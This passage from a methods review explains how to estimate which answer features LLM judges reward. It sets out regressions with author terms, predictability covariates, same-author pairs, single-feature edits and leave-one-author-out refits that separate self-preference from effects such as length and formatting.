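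With two authors, a single column marking the judge's own answers is enough, but larger pools need more columns. In the pool with the judge, its sibling and two unrelated models, the judge and its sibling write the longer answers and have author effects of 0.5 and 0.3. A fit on length alone gives length a weight of 0.36. Adding a column for the judge's own answers lowers that weight only to 0.29, because the judge also favours its sibling's long answers. Using one term per author lowers it to 0.2.

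Researchers developed this regression to correct rankings of models. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The benchmark rewarded long answers. GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate was 22.9% when its prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible. The regression for model m against baseline b is

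P(m preferred) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ·tanh(Δlength/SD) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·difficulty)

The θ terms are the author effects. The tanh function flattens large differences in length, and the last term accounts for instructions that are hard for the baseline. Setting the length term to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the prompts. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for the increase is modest (p = 0.07).

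Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues want to measure author effects and treat length as a nuisance. Someone who wants to know what a judge values needs the length effect, with author effects as the nuisance, and can get it from φ in the same regression. Each model has its own φ, estimated from pairs with the same two authors, so φ doesn't include any preference for one author over another. The disadvantage is that the fit gives a separate length weight for each model.

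In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang apply a method they call style control to human votes. They estimate one weight for the whole pool for each of four features: tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. They divide each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500. Length had by far the largest weight. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *RSI Arena* that style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

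The best evidence of how much author terms change real weights comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted weights for 13 features to 127,092 votes on answers by 116 models. The table shows how much a difference of one standard deviation in each feature changes the odds of winning.

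| Feature | Without author terms | With author terms | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% | 59% |
| Vocabulary variety | +32.3% | +16.8% | 45% |
| Mean sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% | 89% |

Without author terms, people seem to like long sentences almost as much as bold text, but adding those terms makes the weight on sentence length statistically insignificant. Self-preference didn't cause this change, because the votes came from people. The change shows how strongly differences between authors can affect the weights when some authors are more popular than others. The three large studies of LLM judges' weights don't report the same comparison, although Pagan and colleagues have the data for it.

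### What author terms cost

Author terms also absorb real differences in quality. If one model's answers are consistently more thorough and the judge rewards this, the fit attributes the resulting preference to that model's author term. The weight on thoroughness then depends only on differences among answers by the same model.

Zilinskas and colleagues face the same problem when they ask what a ranking loses by controlling for formatting. A model's average use of bold text, lists and headers correlates at 0.60 with its rating. Controlling for formatting removes a bias if formatting sways voters regardless of content, but it removes a useful signal if better models write better organised answers. They conclude that they can't tell from the votes how much each effect contributes to the correlation.

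The original ranking correlates at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability. The correlation falls to 0.703 after controlling for formatting and to 0.635 after controlling for all the features, but both changes are within the margin of error. Because this comparison doesn't show which ranking is more accurate, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the original and adjusted rankings together.

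Author terms can't remove confounders that vary between answers by the same author. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. Arena's *sentiment control*, a later extension of the method, has a similar limit, since a positive tone may correlate with answer quality.

Author terms also make the weights less precise, because they discard all variation between authors. If a share s of a feature's variance lies within authors, the standard error grows by a factor of about 1/√s. In the two-author example, s is a half and the standard error grows by 41%. If s were a tenth, the standard error would more than triple, and the researcher would need ten times as many pairs to recover the lost precision.

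Adding author terms also increases the damage done by errors in rated features, a problem word counts don't have. Suppose clarity replaces length in the example, and the ratings add random error with a variance of 0.5 to each difference. The true differences have a variance of 2, so error makes up a fifth of the observed variance. Only half of the true variance lies within authors, so error makes up a third of the observed variance there. The author-term fit would give a weight of about 0.13 instead of 0.2.

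If a feature doesn't vary within authors, no amount of data can determine its weight. Suppose one model ends every answer with an offer of further help and the others never do. Adding 0.3 to the weight on such offers and subtracting 0.3 from that model's author effect leaves every prediction unchanged. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) gives the general condition for n + 1 authors and p features. The author and feature columns together must have rank n + p, so that no column is a linear combination of the others. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the author terms absorb any feature that is constant for each author. A regression without author terms would still give a weight for the offers of help, possibly with a small standard error, but the data can't separate that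 weight from favour for the model.

Yan also finds that the weights themselves become biased when the number of authors grows but each pair of authors is compared only a few times, and derives a correction. This bias should hardly matter with 11 authors and thousands of comparisons, but it might for a leaderboard with hundreds of models.

Many software packages add a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, and this can partly undo the control. In the two-author example, least squares with a penalty of 0.5 times the squared author effect gives a length weight of 0.325, halfway between the true weight and the uncontrolled one. The penalty shrinks the author effect, so the fit moves some of it into length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues instead penalised the length term, to stop developers from truncating the answers their model was bad at so that the correction would attribute the losses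 to length.

Penalising the author terms as little as possible is the safest choice for the feature weights. Some penalty may be unavoidable, because an author that wins every comparison has an infinite estimated effect in an unpenalised fit, as Fang and colleagues explain.

### Separating the own-text effect from the author effect

With only one judge, the regression can't separate self-preference from the general appeal of the judge's answers. Both effects apply to exactly the same pairs, so the fit returns only their sum. In AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. Any preference for its own text lowers the author effects of all unrelated models by the same amount, just as a better baseline would. The feature weights aren't affected, because they don't depend on how the sum is divided between the two effects.

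Adding a second judge makes it possible to separate the effect of authorship from that of content. Suppose two models each compare their own answers with the other's. With the features held fixed, the first favours its own answers by 0.7 in log-odds and the second favours its own by 0.1. If both have the same own-text effect, that effect is the average, 0.4, and both judges prefer the content of the first model's answers by 0.3. If the own-text effects may differ, the researcher needs a third judge that wrote neither set of answers. If this judge prefers the first model's answers by 0.5, the own-text effects are 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. This calculation assumes that the third judge has no special preference for either model, so it is better to use several such judges. Human scores for the same answers can also serve as the reference, as in the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues.

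The regression should usually let the own-text effect differ between judges, because a single shared γ would hide the variation. In the experiment with selected story sentences by Chae and colleagues, the standard deviation of the effect across judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points on the seven-point scale, depending on the quality scored.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute by a different team from the one behind length-controlled AlpacaEval, put judges and authors into one Bayesian regression. For scores from 1 to 10, the underlying scale is

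φ = β₀ + β₁(judge) + β₂·author + β₃(judge, author)

Here β₁ is a judge's leniency. "Author" is +1 for one model and −1 for the other, so β₂ is half the gap between them, and β₃ has a separate value for each combination of judge and author. In the example, a human and two LLM judges score answers by two models, and each LLM judge comes from the same family as one of the models. The first LLM judge seems to favour the model from its own family, but the uncertainty ranges partly overlap, and adding β₃ improves the fit only slightly. All the scores are simulated, so the example demonstrates the method but isn't evidence about real judges.

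Their model for pairwise verdicts comes closer to fitted feature weights, because it gives each judge its own weight on length. However, it has no β₃, and all judges share the same effect for each pair of authors. If one judge favours a related model that writes longer responses, that judge's length weight can include some of this preference.

A researcher could fix this by combining the two models. The first step would be to fit each judge separately, with feature weights and a term for every author, which would keep preferences for particular authors from distorting the weights. The second would be to put the author effects in a table of judges by authors and subtract the row and column means, which would measure self-preference and family effects. None of these studies tests this procedure. Adding models to the table would help more than adding trials, as Żatuchin calculated for his own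 design.

Effect sizes from such tables depend on how the effect is defined, so the definition is worth checking before comparing them. Awuni and colleagues report a family effect of 8.4 percentage points for Gemma 2, which is the gap between the value for its own family's judge and the average for the other three. After subtracting row and column means, the value for its own family's judge is 6.3 points. The adjusted values in a column add up to zero, so the other three average −2.1, and 6.3 − (−2.1) = 8.4.

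### Predictability as a covariate

A researcher who suspects that the judge rewards familiar text can add the text's predictability to the regression. Awuni and colleagues ran each answer through the judge once more and averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in its first 400 characters. The averages were −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Adding this measure to their regression shrank the family effect.

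Controlling for predictability can correct a feature weight that author terms alone leave wrong. For the invented judge that rewards predictable text, the length weight falls from 0.4 with author terms alone to 0.2 when predictability is added.

As before, 0.2 is the full effect of adding words only if the extra words don't make a text more predictable. If they do, the covariate removes part of the effect.

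Predictability is a poor substitute for author terms. If the judge responds directly to authorship, predictability helps only as far as it indicates the author. In the two-author example, suppose the judge's answers are also one unit more predictable to it than the rival's, and predictability varies as much within authors as length does. Adding predictability without author terms then lowers the length weight only from 0.45 to 0.35.

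Also, many commercial judges don't reveal the probabilities they assign to a text. Another model's perplexity is easy to calculate, but it measures how familiar the text is to that model rather than to the judge. Zilinskas and colleagues tried using perplexity from a French language model on an earlier release of their data and found that it added nothing beyond length and readability.

### Leaving out the judge's relatives

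Dropping the judge's own answers and those of related models removes the own-text and family effects without adding terms to the fit. In the four-author pool, dropping only the judge's answers leaves the length weight at 0.32, but dropping its sibling's as well lowers it to 0.2.

The weight reaches 0.2 only because the judge has no preference between the two remaining authors. In a real pool, it may prefer some unrelated authors to others, which will still affect the weights. Relationships between models can also be hard to identify when one was trained on another's text.

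Excluding a judge's own answers can also create differences between judges. If a study drops Claude's answers for a Claude judge and GPT's answers for a GPT judge, the two judges choose from different pools, so their fitted weights may differ even if their preferences are the same. A single pool of answers by authors unrelated to any of the judges would be better for comparing them.

### Pairs by the same author

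If one model wrote both answers, its author effect cancels, even if that model is the judge. In the two-author example, fitting a judge's choices between its own answers would give a length weight of 0.2, even without author terms in the fit.

AlpacaEval happens to include comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo judged pairs of its own answers, so self-preference can't explain the results. Its detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3% against its ordinary ones (log-odds of +0.59), and its concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% (log-odds of −1.21). This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 Turbo prefers longer answers from the same author, though the prompts changed the amount of information as well as the length.

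Two answers that a model writes under the same instructions are often very alike, which makes the weights imprecise. Varying the instructions makes the answers differ more but adds a confounder. For example, answers written under an instruction to be concise may leave out important steps, and the judge may penalise them for that. A term for each instruction would help in the same way as a term for each author. Fitting a judge's weights only to same-author pairs of full answers, with or without such terms, remains a proposal.

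The method also assumes that the judge weighs features the same way no matter who wrote the answers. A researcher can check this by fitting the weights separately for each author.

### Editing one feature

A stronger design changes one feature and keeps everything else the same. For example, a script could remove the bold markers from an answer, and the judge would compare the two versions in both orders. Both versions have the same words and the same author, so a consistent preference for one must come from the bolding. Zilinskas and colleagues call for randomised experiments on presentation, as do Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, but neither team has run one.

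The experiment needs a fair number of answers. Detecting an effect of 0.2 in log-odds with 80% power takes about 800 independent pairs.

Changing features such as length or tone usually requires a model, so the edit can also change the authorship. If another model lengthens one of the judge's answers, the new version is partly in that model's words, and the judge may reject it because it sounds less familiar. The earlier experiments with rewriting and synonyms show that such changes can affect a judge's verdict. One proposed solution is to have the same model rewrite the answer twice, once at the original length and once longer.

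Even a clean edit measures only the effect of that edit. A judge that rejects padded lists may still like long answers that contain more information. Correctness is harder to test this way because changing an answer's conclusion usually means changing the reasoning too. But for formatting, an edit is probably the best available check on a fitted weight. If removing bold text doesn't change the judge's choices but the regression gives bold a large weight, that weight reflects something else correlated with bold text.

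### Refitting without one author

The test proposed for Pagan and colleagues' letters can be used on any pool with several authors. A researcher can leave out each author in turn, refit the weights, and compare the change in weights with the changes from removing the same number of pairs at random. Zilinskas and colleagues left out one developer at a time to check their benchmark correlations, but did not check their feature weights this way.

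The test can miss a large bias. These are the length weights in the four-author pool without author terms, where the true weight is 0.2:

| Author left out | Length weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| The judge | 0.32 |
| The judge's sibling | 0.40 |
| Either unrelated model | 0.36 |

When one model's answers are left out at a time, the fitted weights look fairly stable, staying between 0.32 and 0.40, but the true value is far outside that range. If the judge's own answers are removed, those of its sibling model still link length with the judge's favour, and vice versa. Leaving out whole model families works better. Adding author terms works better still, giving a weight of 0.2 in all four refits. A large difference between the weights with and without author terms is therefore a more sensitive warning sign than a change in any single refit.

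Real refits also need a lot of data, as *RSI Arena* shows. In this project, ten AI agents each trained a version of the same base model, people voted on the answers, and the agents then trained their models further. Huang and colleagues fitted style control separately to the 795 votes from the first round and the 1,096 from the second. The weight on length rose from 0.169 to 0.394, and the weight on bold text fell from 0.223 to −0.007. Each change is only about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain both. The voters and questions also changed between the rounds.

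When a dataset doesn't record who wrote the answers, the closest substitute is to refit the weights separately for each data source, as Cao and colleagues did. However, the questions also differ between sources, so a change in the weights could come from either the questions or the authors.

### Matching the controls to the causes

The best control depends on what causes the judge's self-preference. The table gives the length weight (or the clarity weight, for inflated ratings) in the invented two-author pool, where the true weight is always 0.2.

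| Control | Judge responds to authorship itself | Judge rewards predictable text | Judge likes a measured feature of its own answers | Judge inflates its own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.35 |
| One term per author | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Predictability, no author terms | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Author terms and predictability | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
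| No answers by the judge or its relatives | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Same-author pairs | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Editing one feature | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Refitting without one author (larger pools) | May reveal the bias | May reveal part of it | Weight stays the same | May reveal the bias |

If a judge rewards predictable text, the effect of an edit depends on how much it changes the text's predictability. Different edits can then give different results, and the whole range is correct because each value is the real effect of a particular edit.

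The last column assumes that the judge inflates all its own ratings by the same amount. Author terms then correct the clarity weight, but the author effect no longer measures self-preference. If the verdict follows the real clarity plus an own-text effect of 0.5, the author effect is 0.3, because the inflated ratings already account for the other 0.2. If the judge inflates the ratings of its own bad answers more than those of its good ones, author terms can't fully correct the clarity weight. Ratings from an unrelated model are the better remedy.

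Author terms are the best starting point for most studies because they require no new verdicts, only a record of who wrote each answer. Same-author pairs and edits are worth the extra effort when an important feature hardly varies among each author's answers.

### What to disclose about the candidate pool

Readers can judge how far authorship may have affected a set of weights only if they know who wrote the candidates. The following list is a proposal that follows from the algebra and the examples. A researcher who publishes fitted weights should state:

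- which models wrote the candidates, and how many pairs each combination of authors contributed
- what share of the pairs contain an answer by the judge or a related model
- each author's average on every feature, and how much of the feature's variance lies between authors
- the weights with and without author terms, in raw units as well as standardised ones
- which model rated the features that need a reader
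- which pairs the analysis left out, including ties and pairs on which the two orders disagreed.

In the two-author pool, the length weight was 0.45 without author terms and 0.2 with them, so more than half of the uncontrolled weight came from the difference between the two models.
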